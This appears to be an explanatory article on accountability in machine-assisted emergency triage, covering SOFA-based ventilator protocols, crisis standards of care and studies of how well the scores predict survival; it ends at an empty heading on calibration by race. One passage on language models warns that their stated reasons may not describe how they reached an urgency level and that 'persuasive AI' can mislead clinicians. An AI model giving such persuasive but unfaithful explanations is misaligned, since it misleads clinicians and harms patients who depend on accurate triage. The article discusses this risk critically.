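# Machine-assisted triage in emergencies: who answers for the decisions and how they are reviewed

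## What is triage, and what changes when a machine takes part?

Triage means sorting people by priority when care, time or supplies cannot reach everyone at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort. According to *Triage* (Christian, 2019), traders in fifteenth-century markets used it for grouping goods by quality and price, long before surgeons used it for the wounded. Emergency departments practise triage every day, as do ambulance crews after crashes and armies after battles, and governments face a similar task when vaccines or relief money run short. For most of that history, people did the sorting, using experience and a few rules. Over the past two decades, planners have added numerical scores to the rules, and researchers have built computer models, and lately language models and robots, to take over more of the assessment. The person who turns a patient away still has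 to justify the decision, but part of the justification may now be a number that person did not work out and cannot check.

### Everyday triage and rationing

*Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) sets three conditions for triage in the strict sense. Care must be at least modestly scarce. A health worker, often called the triage officer, must assess each patient, usually in a brief examination. The officer must also follow an established plan, typically a set of criteria or a sequence of steps. A legislature that divides up a health budget is not doing triage, because nobody examines a patient, nor is a doctor who chooses on a whim, without a plan. The paper also distinguishes triage from two broader terms, allocation and rationing. Allocation is any distribution, scarce or not (the paper's example is a host seating dinner guests), while rationing is distribution by some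 system when there is too little to meet every need.

Triage in an ordinary emergency department involves very little rationing. A nurse sorts the arrivals and the sickest go first, but everyone who stays gets treatment. The usual harm from a mistake is delay. Under-triage, ranking someone as less urgent than they are, can still kill that patient. Over-triage, the opposite error, takes staff and space from people in greater need.

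Christian describes routine triage as sorting and prioritising patients, and disaster triage as also allocating resources, so that some patients go without care they would normally have received. The officer's concern shifts from the patient in the bed to everyone who might need it, and Christian notes that very few clinicians have any practice at this. He also points out that patients refused intensive care may survive and those admitted may still die. The officer therefore has to estimate how much difference the bed would make, which is much harder than estimating how sick somebody is.

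### From the battlefield to the hospital protocol

Most historians credit the first formal triage system to Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's Imperial Guard. In his memoir of the 1812 Russian campaign, he wrote that the dangerously wounded should come first, "without regard to rank or distinction". In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued that surgeons should concentrate on those who needed immediate treatment and would probably benefit from it, and put off both the slightly hurt and those who would probably die anyway. A surgical manual from the First World War advised that even a soldier whom the surgeons could save might have to wait if his operation would use up the time in which they could treat a dozen others.

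Other planners of that war wanted the lightly wounded treated first, because they could soon fight again. American military doctors in North Africa followed the same logic in 1943, when they gave their first shipment of penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea ahead of soldiers with infected wounds. Iserson and Moskop collect these cases, which show how early the disagreement began. Like any triage rule now written into software, each of these rules rests on a view about whom the system is for, and medical knowledge cannot settle which view is right.

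Civilian hospitals adopted triage late, and the first systematic description of it in their emergency departments dates from 1964. Written plans for rationing intensive care came later still, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, when planners in Ontario drew up the first protocol for deciding who should enter intensive care if the beds ran out. Researchers then tested such rules on old records. *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool*, for instance, used the charts of patients in two intensive care units during eight weeks of peak occupancy. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, governments in Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand prepared protocols modelled on Ontario's.

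Christian (2019) knew of no reported incident in which anyone had used an intensive-care protocol to ration care. Bellevue Hospital in New York came close in 2012, when Hurricane Sandy threatened its power supply. Staff expected to have six working outlets for 50 intensive-care patients and drew up a list of who would get them, according to *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), the proceedings of a workshop held by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. That changed with Covid-19, at least in Europe. *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* (Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee at a hospital in Alcorcón, Spain, that assessed real patients during the first wave to select candidates for life support.

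### Conventional, contingency and crisis care

Disaster planners divide hospital care into three stages as demand outgrows supply, a scheme that *Refining Surge Capacity* (Hick, Barbera and Kelen, 2009) proposed. The definitions here come from *Rapid Expert Consultation on Crisis Standards of Care for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hick and Hanfling, 2020). Conventional care is the everyday service. Contingency care begins when demand starts to exceed the supply of staff, equipment or drugs, and the hospital adapts while keeping care functionally equivalent to usual care, for example by putting a stable patient on a transport ventilator. Crisis care begins when shortages make equivalent care impossible. The official rules for this stage, called crisis standards of care, have the stated aim of saving the most lives, even though some patients will die who would have survived in normal times.

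Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee behind the 2020 document, explained in his covering letter that while supplies last, doing the best for each patient is also doing the best for the group, since the group's outcome is only the sum of the individual ones. In a crisis, the two are no longer the same. For this reason, Hick and Hanfling want triage kept separate from bedside care, and crisis plans often define "triage officer" more narrowly than Iserson and Moskop do, as a clinician or committee who allocates the resource and does not treat the patients concerned.

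Hospitals are meant to enter the crisis stage when an indicator, such as the number of free beds, reaches a trigger point. The Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine), whose reports of 2009, 2012 and 2013 laid the groundwork, also expected the state government to make a formal declaration. But *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a discussion paper that the academy published in August 2021, reports that state-level thresholds such as "no intensive-care beds left" generally failed, because hospitals found ways to stretch their capacity past them or because one hospital crossed the line while its neighbour did not. Only Arizona and New Mexico formally declared crisis standards that permitted ventilator triage, and apparently no hospital in either state then carried it out.

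Rationing happened anyway, but not openly. The paper cites physicians who said in confidence that they had decided not to offer ventilation to patients who would have received it in normal times. Some of them confused scarcity with futility, judging that a treatment could do no good when it was only in short supply. This was very bad for accountability. Without a declaration, no protocol was in force, and a family could easily mistake a rationing decision for an ordinary medical one.

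### Four kinds of machine

A tool can inform, recommend or decide in triage, in increasing order of influence. It informs when it supplies a measurement or an estimate and leaves the ranking to a person. It recommends when it supplies a ranking or category that a person accepts or rejects. It decides when its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. The technology only partly determines the role, because whoever writes the rules for using the tool can move it from one role to another.

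The simplest kind is a **fixed points score**. A committee chooses in advance which signs count and how many points each earns, and anyone with the chart can repeat the sum by hand. The best known is the SOFA score, which rates how badly six organ systems are failing on a scale from 0 to 24. A score serves as information when a doctor only looks at it, and as a recommendation when a protocol converts it into a priority group. Some protocols exclude every patient above a cut-off, in which case the score nearly determines the decision unless the rules let the triage officer depart from it.

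Most of the rationing rules that authorities used or drafted in the Covid-19 pandemic were of this kind, not trained AI. Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, found 52 distinct triage protocols for critical care, only one of which used machine learning. They class 29 of the 52 as "algorithmic", by which they mean a fixed series of yes-or-no steps rather than machine learning. American plans were similar. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found usable public guidelines in 26 states, 24 of which told hospitals to rank patients with an objective scoring system.

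These scores are relevant to machine-assisted triage because they raise the same questions of accountability in a simpler form. Someone far from the bedside chose the score and the cut-off, someone else applied them to the patient, and the patient had no say in either. Anyone can follow the arithmetic of a points score, so any remaining difficulty in answering for the decision does not come from opaque software.

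In a **model trained on past patients**, a computer sets the weights. Developers give it records of earlier cases and their outcomes, and it finds the combination of signs that best predicts, say, death. The only machine-learning protocol in the review by Fiest and colleagues worked this way, using age, vital signs and blood tests. Such a model usually informs, by giving a risk, or recommends, by giving a priority level. It would decide if a hospital let it reorder a queue without anyone checking. Its predictions also reflect how doctors treated those earlier patients, including any whom they gave up on too soon, and clinicians often cannot tell why it ranked one patient above another.

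A **language model** is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, like the ones behind popular chatbots. In triage it can inform staff by summarising a nurse's notes, or recommend an urgency level and give reasons for it. Those reasons need scrutiny because they read like a colleague's explanation but may not describe how the system arrived at the level. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025), a scoping review (a survey that maps what researchers have studied), lists the risk of "persuasive AI" misleading its users among the topics the field has neglected.

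A **sensor or robot that assesses casualties** gathers the evidence itself, for instance by estimating breathing or spotting heavy bleeding through a camera. It informs when it sends the readings to a medic, and recommends when it tags each casualty with a category. A robot that chooses which casualty to approach next is already deciding something, because the person it reaches last may also be the last to get help. Such machines may not fit Iserson and Moskop's definition of triage. The definition requires an established plan, which suits a computer very well, but it also requires a health worker who assesses each patient face to face, and here there may be none.

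### How much of the research has reached real use

Little of the published research on AI in disaster medicine reports validation on outside data or real cases. Peralta, Msheik and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Disaster Medicine*, searched the literature up to the end of January 2026 and included 168 studies. The largest group, 43 studies, developed an algorithm or model. Only 13 reported such validation, and two reported prospective validation, which tests a model on events as they unfold. Another 34 reported no validation.

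Those counts are only a rough guide to triage, because the review also covers early warning, supply routing and many other uses, and places only ten studies in the domain of mass casualty incidents. It left out purely military applications, where one would expect to find casualty robots. Its table also cites the same two papers as examples of both external and prospective validation, so those categories are not clearly separated. Even a generous recount, though, would leave most of the field untested outside the laboratory.

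*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, a review of 27 papers, points the same way. It concludes that all research on AI triage models so far has been retrospective, run on data that hospitals already held. Only four of its papers were prospective, and those were surveys and interviews. But the evidence is weaker than the review's wording suggests. Its search ended in July 2025, and it excluded papers that did not discuss ethics or law, so it could have missed a clinical trial that reported only waiting times and deaths. It is safer to conclude that the ethical debate has gone on largely without trials to inform it.

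### Answerability, liability and blame

Responsibility for a triage decision can mean answerability, liability or blame. Answerability is the duty to explain the decision to those with a right to know, such as the family, the hospital or an inquiry. Liability is exposure to legal penalties or damages. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted wrongly, and it is fair only if that person had enough knowledge and control to have acted differently.

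A case from *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* shows how the duty to explain a decision, legal liability and blame can separate. The state had just delivered several ventilators to a hospital, but a clinician there who was weighing whom to ventilate did not know. Someone passed on the news in time. If nobody had, and a patient had died without a ventilator while the new ones were in a storeroom, the clinician would have owed the family an explanation. Whether a court could award damages would have depended on state law, which in some places gave doctors broad immunity during the pandemic. Blame would have fallen more naturally on whoever knew of the delivery and failed to tell the ward. If a model had made the recommendation using the previous day's ventilator count, the clinician would still have owed an explanation, but the company that built the model, the managers who bought it and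 whoever should have updated the count might also have been at fault.

Lawmakers can also impose liability without blame. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* reports a proposal to make vendors pay for algorithmic faults even when the vendors were not negligent. It also reports the opposite worry, that developers may escape liability by warning of possible errors. Under another proposal in the review, everyone involved in building and using the tool would share responsibility. Sharing responsibility might work for compensation, through a common fund, but it seems less promising for answerability, since a bereaved family needs a particular person who can say what happened.

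### Before, during and after the emergency

Accountability can apply at three stages. Before the emergency, officials choose the rule or model, test it, and decide who will apply it and who may override it. This is the only stage when the public can debate the rule before anyone knows whom it will hurt. American states used this opportunity unevenly. Half of the 26 guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues examined reported community involvement, but 11 did not discuss who should make the decisions. None included plans for the state to oversee how hospitals used the guideline or discussed whether anyone had validated it.

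During the emergency, hospitals need to know what is happening and correct problems while doing so can still help the patient. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* urges hospital commanders to track every current or impending rationing decision and asks clinicians to document decisions well enough for a later quality review. At a National Academies workshop, the emergency physician John Hick argued that a hospital actively triaging patients needs someone to ask at each stage whether this is still the best thing to do.

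Triage decisions are reviewed afterwards. At the same workshop, Dan Hanfling, Hick's co-author on the 2020 guidance, proposed a federal team modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates American air crashes. The team would reach a disaster quickly and start collecting data while events were still fresh. Speed matters because a review can examine only the records that were kept. With a trained model, the relevant records include the version in use and the data it received, as well as the doctor's note.

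## How does a scoring protocol decide who gets a ventilator?

Nearly every ventilator protocol starts from the SOFA score, which measures organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24. Protocols differ in how they turn that score into a priority ranking and in what else they consider, so two hospitals with identical patients can give the last available ventilator to different people.

### The SOFA score, organ by organ

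Members of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine devised the score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published the final version in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. The score assigns 0 to 4 points to each of the six organ systems and weights them equally. The ranges below follow the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), a voluntary protocol whose 2007 draft many other states followed.

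| System | Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in (PaO2/FiO2, mmHg) | above 400 | 300–400 | 200–300 | 100–200 | below 100 |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | above 150 | 100–150 | 50–100 | 20–50 | below 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12 or more |
| Circulation | Blood pressure and the drugs needed to keep it up | normal | mean pressure below 70 mmHg | low-dose dopamine | more dopamine, or low-dose adrenaline or noradrenaline | high doses of any of the three |
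| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | below 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dL) | below 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | 5 or more |

Bilirubin and creatinine are waste products that build up in the blood when the liver and kidneys, respectively, fail. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates eye opening, speech and movement, from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). The circulation row depends partly on doctors' decisions, since a patient gets more points when doctors start or increase the drugs that keep blood pressure up.

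*Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* points out that the score's designers mainly wanted to describe and monitor organ failure, not to predict who would die. New York still uses the total as a proxy for the risk of death. The Task Force knew of studies that questioned this use, but kept the score until somebody developed a better one, because it is easy to add up and needs few laboratory tests.

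### New York's exclusion list and colour codes

The stated goal of New York's protocol is to save the most lives. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law defined survival as getting through the present illness, regardless of how long the patient might live afterwards. The protocol covers every adult in hospital who needs a ventilator, whether for influenza or any other reason.

In the first step, the attending doctor checks for conditions that bring death almost at once even with aggressive treatment. The list names four:

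- certain cardiac arrests, such as one that nobody witnessed or one that keeps recurring
- very low blood pressure that neither fluids nor drugs can correct
- a brain injury so severe that the patient does not move in response to pain
- burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less

A fifth entry covers any other condition with the same outlook. The 2007 draft had a longer list. Han and Koch (2020), who both worked on the guidelines, explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that many of its entries were too ambiguous to predict death accurately. The Task Force removed kidney dialysis because it does not predict death in the short term, and metastatic cancer "with poor prognosis" because doctors could interpret that phrase in many ways. Florida and Utah excluded people with a do-not-resuscitate order, but the Task Force declined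 to do so because such an order concerns only resuscitation and does not mean that the patient would refuse a ventilator.

In the second step, the SOFA score determines a colour. The same four colours return at each later assessment, with stricter conditions.

| Colour | First assessment | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: first priority | 7 or less, or only one organ failing | 7 or less and falling (11 or less and falling, for a patient who began as yellow) | 7 or less and still falling clearly |
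| Yellow: if ventilators remain | 8 to 11 | 7 or less, unchanged | 7 or less, with only a small fall |
| Blue: no ventilator while they are scarce | above 11, or an exclusion condition | above 11, an exclusion condition, or 8 to 11 and unchanged | above 11, an exclusion condition, or 7 or less and unchanged |
| Green: no ventilator needed | no significant organ failure | coming off the ventilator | coming off the ventilator |

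Patients coded red have a moderate risk of death and will probably survive with a ventilator but not without one. The sickest patients are coded blue and receive other treatment or palliative care, unless a ventilator is left over.

Within a colour, nobody may compare one patient's health with another's. The Task Force did not believe that a score of 5 meant a lower risk of death than a score of 6, so it treated everyone in a colour as having about the same chance of survival. If three adults in the red group need one free ventilator, the triage officer draws lots, and draws again each time another becomes free. A child in the group would go ahead of the adults. The Task Force also objected on ethical grounds that if one patient's treatment depended mainly on the health of the others, doctors would have to give up their duty to the individual, in what it called "a war of all against all".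 It feared that direct comparison would worsen existing bias and lead officers to take ventilators away too early.

Han and Koch's claim that patients are not competing with one another is hard to accept. A yellow patient waits because there are red patients, and one extra point, from 7 to 8, puts someone behind everybody with a lower score. The ban only limits comparison to a few broad bands. Broad bands make sense if the score cannot support finer distinctions, but then it seems strange to rely on a one-point difference at the boundary.

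### Losing a ventilator

In New York, a patient gets a ventilator for a trial period. The attending doctor recalculates the patient's SOFA score after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that. A patient whose condition stays the same can still lose priority. For example, a patient who scores 6 on arrival and stays at 6 drops from red to yellow at 48 hours and to blue at 120 hours.

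This step allows withdrawal triage, which means taking a resource from one patient to give it to another. If a red patient is waiting, the officer first looks for blue patients on ventilators, then for yellow ones, and draws lots if there are several of the same colour. Red patients keep their ventilators even when other red patients are waiting. If nobody is waiting, everybody keeps theirs. The officer cannot act between official assessments unless a patient develops an exclusion condition.

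The length of the trial is a compromise. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law explains that 24-hour trials would give more people a turn but require staff to remove more patients from ventilators, while longer trials would give fewer people a turn. The clinicians who advised the Task Force chose 48 and 120 hours based on what they expected of severe influenza, and the Task Force wanted those times adjusted once doctors had data on the actual virus.

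New York's design is fairly typical. Fiest and colleagues found that 19 of the 29 step-by-step protocols in their review included reassessment of patients. Of the 18 that used SOFA to exclude people, ten excluded those with a score above 11.

### The triage officer

New York divides the work between two people. The attending doctor examines the patient, checks for exclusion conditions and calculates the score. The triage officer assigns the colour from the data the doctor sends. Some hospitals may prefer a committee, but a rural hospital may not have enough staff to form one.

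Han and Koch call this separation "role sequestration". It lets the attending doctor keep acting for one patient while an officer considers the whole group. A doctor who has spent days with a family does not also have to order the ventilator's removal, and an officer who has never met the patients has less reason to favour one of them.

The separation is far from complete, because the officer depends on the attending doctor's data. That doctor has a duty to press the patient's case and some opportunity to do so, for instance when rating the patient's responsiveness on the coma scale. The separation also makes it harder to hold someone accountable for the decision, because the officer who makes it never sees the patient. New York allows appeals during the emergency only over procedural errors, alongside a periodic review of all cases.

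### A protocol that counts chronic illness

The best-known alternative is the model hospital policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in April 2020. Every patient who meets the usual medical criteria for intensive care receives a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with lower scores go first. The score combines two factors: the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive, which staff can estimate with SOFA, and whether the patient's life expectancy would be severely limited even without the acute illness. A hospital may simplify the scores into three colour groups.

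*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies eight allocation rules to the records of 2,365 ventilated patients from New York City's first Covid-19 wave. In its Pittsburgh-type rule, a SOFA score below 6 counts as 1 point, 6 to 8 as 2, 9 to 11 as 3, and anything higher as 4. A severe chronic illness adds 4 more. The rule subtracts a point for essential workers and another for people from deprived neighbourhoods, and settles ties by age group and then by lot.

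Their version combines the 2020 policy with parts of a 2021 revision and leaves out the moderate chronic illnesses that the original also counted. The revision replaced SOFA and the list of illnesses with mortality estimates, which the team could not reproduce from its data.

A severe chronic illness adds four points, so a patient who has one scores at least 5, while acute illness alone scores at most 4. Before the one-point deductions, anyone without a severe chronic illness therefore goes ahead of anyone with one, even if the person without it is much sicker at the time.

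### One ventilator, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two adults who need it. Patient A has a SOFA score of 6 and severe heart failure. Patient B has a SOFA score of 10 and no chronic illness.

In New York, heart failure is not on the exclusion list, and it affects A's priority only through the SOFA score. A is red and B is yellow, so A gets the ventilator. Under the Pittsburgh-type protocol, A has 6 points, 2 for the SOFA score and 4 for the heart failure. B has only 3 points, so B gets the ventilator.

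The reversal depends on how staff classify A's illness. The Pittsburgh-type rule adds the four points only if the heart failure is in class IV, the worst on the New York Heart Association's scale, and the patient is frail. If A has class IV heart failure but is not frail, A's total is 2 and A goes first again. Who gets the ventilator would then depend on a judgement about A's frailty, which may rest on a relative's account of how A was managing at home.

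Walsh and colleagues also programmed protocols from Maryland, California and Saskatchewan. The results below assume that A's heart failure meets each protocol's definition of severe.

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | red | yellow | A |
| Pittsburgh-type | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 | B |
| Maryland | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 | B |
| University of California | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 | B |
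| Saskatchewan | exclusion condition, so last | second priority group | B |
| First come, first served | time of arrival | time of arrival | whoever came first |
| Plain lottery | equal chance | equal chance | either |

The last two rules need no score. First come, first served is the normal practice when supplies are adequate. Patients keep the ventilator until they recover or die, so nobody has one taken away. The rule takes no account of who is likely to survive. It also disadvantages people who lack transport or reliable information about the pandemic, and those who delay going to hospital because they distrust hospitals.

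A plain lottery avoids that bias, but the frequency of the draw matters a good deal. In the simulation, every patient who needs a ventilator, including those already using one, enters a new draw each day. If there were enough ventilators each day for nine in ten of these patients, someone who needed one for ten days would have only about a 35% chance of keeping it throughout. New York's Task Force rejected both methods as the main rule because neither favours the patients most likely to survive, but it kept the lottery for choosing between patients who rank equally.

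### Where judgement enters

Even a rule that looks mechanical can depend on human choices, and this is clearest when test results are missing. Walsh and colleagues counted an organ as normal when the records had neither a value for it nor a substitute, which they describe as consistent with practice. Suppose 3 of patient B's 10 points come from bilirubin and the laboratory is too busy to return the result. B's score drops to 7, B becomes red under New York's protocol, and the officer has to draw lots between A and B.

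The error can also hurt the patient later. If B wins the draw and the bilirubin result is available at the 48-hour assessment, B's score appears to rise from 7 to 10, and B could lose the ventilator without having deteriorated. New York's planners foresaw laboratory shortages and described a modified SOFA that drops the platelet count, replaces the bilirubin test with a check for jaundice, and measures oxygen with a skin sensor instead of a blood sample.

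A patient's score also depends on which readings are used, since their condition changes during the day. The simulation used the values closest to 10 a.m. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, a study of the revised score, instead used the worst value for each organ from the first 24 hours of intensive care. The same patient could fall into different bands under the two methods.

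Exclusion criteria leave even more room for interpretation. Walsh and colleagues could not write code for New York's catch-all entry, its entry on uncorrectable low blood pressure, or California's "metastatic cancer with expected survival ≤1 year despite treatment". Doctors at the bedside would have to interpret these phrases, and they might disagree. In New York, if staff cannot find out whether a patient has an exclusion condition, they may assume that the patient has none and go on to the next step.

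New York's chart for the 120-hour assessment assigns no colour to a score between 8 and 11. The red and yellow rows both require 7 or less, which suggests that a patient with such a score should lose priority, but the blue row begins above 11. A programmer has to put these patients in some group, and Walsh and colleagues put everyone above 7 in the lowest one. An officer in a real emergency might have chosen differently, and the family would have had no way to know that the chart left the choice open.

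Planners make the most important judgement before anyone meets a patient, when they choose a time horizon. Patient A goes first if the aim is to get people through the present illness, but may go last if the aim is to favour those likely to live for years afterwards. More accurate measurement would not resolve this difference, because success means a different outcome under each protocol.

New York's protocol leaves some room for judgement. For children, the attending doctor's clinical judgement replaces the SOFA score in the second step. For adults, software could read the colour from the chart once it had the data, but the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wanted officers to decide each case individually and consider "all relevant clinical factors". It is unclear how far this allows an officer to depart from the chart.

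### SOFA-2

In 2025 researchers published SOFA-2, a revision of the 1996 score. It keeps the six organ systems and the 0-to-4 scale. The revision drew on more than three million intensive-care admissions, according to *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*.

The score was revised mainly because treatment had changed. The old score gives two points for low-dose dopamine, which doctors have since largely replaced with other drugs. One of these, vasopressin, is not in the old table. *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* explains that the old score also could not properly account for newer, less invasive ways of supporting organs. SOFA-2 adds current drugs and devices and revises the thresholds, with the largest changes in the scores for the lungs, circulation and kidneys. According to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, the developers also planned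 to add the gut and the immune system but dropped both because the proposed measures were not good enough.

For triage, the most useful change may be the substitute measurements. Staff can now score the lungs from a skin sensor's oxygen reading when they have no arterial blood sample, so fewer missing values are counted as normal. But the new score predicts death only slightly better than the old one. The developers also tested it against deaths in intensive care, which exclude people who die after leaving the unit. The number of these deaths depends partly on when hospitals discharge patients and how short of beds they are.

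SOFA-2 gives a higher score than the original SOFA in 11% of patients, as *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis* reports, and a lower one in others. Earlier reports had compared only the overall distribution of scores, so *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* examined how individual patients' scores change. These changes matter for any protocol with fixed cut-offs, such as New York's, whose limits of 7 and 11 are based on the original score. A hospital that used SOFA-2 with the 2015 charts without adjusting the cut-offs could move a patient from red to yellow even though the patient's condition had not changed.

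## How well do these scores predict survival, and whom do they fail?

A ventilator protocol can save the most lives only if the patients it ranks last are the most likely to die. Researchers checked this against hospital records during and after the Covid-19 pandemic and found that SOFA often predicted survival poorly in the patients the protocols were meant for. Their results depend on two measures of accuracy, discrimination and calibration, and a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

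### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates those who die from those who live. Suppose two patients die, with scores of 12 and 7, and three survive, with scores of 9, 6 and 4. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient who died had the higher score in every pair except 7 and 9, so the discrimination is five sixths, or 0.83. Researchers call this number the area under the curve, or AUC. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a coin toss.

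A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match the observed ones. If it gives each of ten patients a 30% risk of death, about three of them would be expected to die. If only one does, the model overpredicts. A SOFA total is not a percentage, so researchers fit a formula that converts each total into a risk before they check calibration.

A model that gave every patient the hospital's average death rate would be well calibrated overall but useless for ranking. Predicting half of each patient's true risk would make a model badly calibrated without changing the order of patients. Calibration within each group still matters for triage, even though the officer only needs an order, because the same score can mean different risks in different groups. If 8 points meant a 20% risk of death in young patients and a 40% risk in old ones, ranking everyone together by points would put some people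 in the wrong order, however well the score worked within each age group.

### SOFA in Covid patients

In *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality*, Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested SOFA on Covid patients just before doctors put them on a ventilator, when a triage officer would have had to choose. They used each patient's worst readings from the previous 48 hours. The patients came from 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States, according to ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*. Of the 972 who met the criteria, 675 had the data for a score, and 400 of those died or went to a hospice. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* gives the AUC as 0.59. This means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA would have picked out the one who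 died 59% of the time, and age alone predicted death significantly better.

One likely reason is that most of these patients had only one badly failing organ. Most scored 3 or 4 for the lungs, while about 95% scored 0 or 1 for circulation and for the liver. The total combines scores for six organ systems, but for most of these patients the five other than the lungs added little.

Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024), in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, repeated the comparison on 2,648 Covid patients from five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, about a quarter of whom needed intensive care. Age again predicted death better than SOFA did. When they ran the same test on 75,601 intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015, SOFA was the better predictor. The score therefore has some value in an ordinary intensive care unit, but planners could not assume that it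 would work as well for a new disease. Many guidelines also treated a score of 6 or more as a sign of poor prospects, yet two thirds of the New Haven patients who scored that high survived.

*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports a much better AUC, 0.88, in 320 Covid patients with severe respiratory distress at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them went on a ventilator, and this mixture probably inflates the AUC, since it is fairly easy to distinguish someone who needs extra oxygen from someone whose organs are shutting down. A triage officer has a harder task because every candidate is already sick enough to need a ventilator.

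Repeated scores may predict survival better than a single one. In *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, the first score had an AUC of 0.57, and the average over the whole stay had an AUC of 0.77. This gives some support to protocols that reassess patients, but less than it seems to, because clinicians can't calculate that average on the first day and it includes days when some patients were already dying.

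### Adding age

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested whether adding age to SOFA improves its predictions. They studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022, and chose the sample so that 90% had Covid-19. None of the hospitals had run out of ventilators. The team used 12 hospitals around Chicago to build a new score and ten around St Louis to test it. The formula is

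SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

so each decade of life counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 38-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 gets 15.2, and a 78-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets 20.6. SOFA alone would put the older patient first, while the new score puts the younger one first.

In St Louis the new score had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for SOFA alone. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66, which is the Chicago figure.) When Hermsen and colleagues grouped the St Louis patients' SOFA totals on arrival into New York's three colour bands, the AUC fell to 0.51, barely better than chance.

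| Patients | Source | SOFA alone | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, just before ventilation | Raschke and colleagues | 0.59 | age did better |
| Covid, all admissions | Sherak and colleagues | 0.68 | age: 0.80 |
| Covid, intensive care only | Sherak and colleagues | 0.56 | age: 0.70 |
| General intensive care, 2014–15 | Sherak and colleagues | 0.74 | age: 0.63 |
| Life support, 90% Covid, St Louis | Hermsen and colleagues | 0.54 | SOFA plus age: 0.62 |

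Calibration was even worse by age. In St Louis, SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. A protocol that ignores age therefore gives older patients the same priority as younger people who are much more likely to survive, which in one sense favours the older patients.

Hermsen and colleagues conclude that protocols should include age, which many American states removed for fear of breaking discrimination law. Their evidence on prediction is good, but some of the gap in deaths between older and younger patients may come from human decisions rather than frailty. They counted a transfer to hospice as a death, and doctors and families may choose hospice sooner for a patient of 85 than for one of 35. Adding age improves a weak score, but the resulting AUC of 0.62 is still poor.

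### Two guidelines, the same patients

In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied New York's protocol and the original Pittsburgh policy to 40,439 admissions of ventilated patients at 208 American hospitals, all from before the pandemic. New York's rules put 3,612 admissions in the lowest priority group and Pittsburgh's put 1,738 there, but only 655 were in both. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Of the admissions that New York's rules put in the lowest group, Pittsburgh's put 1,434 in the highest. The reverse happened with another 580.

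Some of this disagreement is deliberate, since Pittsburgh's policy also counts chronic illness, while New York's considers only whether the patient will survive the current illness. But the outcomes are hard to defend under either policy's aim. Of the patients New York's rules ranked last, 39% left hospital alive, as did 56% of those Pittsburgh's ranked last. Refusing ventilators to these groups would also have freed few machines, because New York's lowest group used 10.5% of all ventilator hours and Pittsburgh's used 5%.

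When Wunsch and colleagues used the worst reading from the first day instead of the earliest, the SOFA score changed for 60% of admissions, and for nearly a fifth it changed by two points or more.

### Calibration by race

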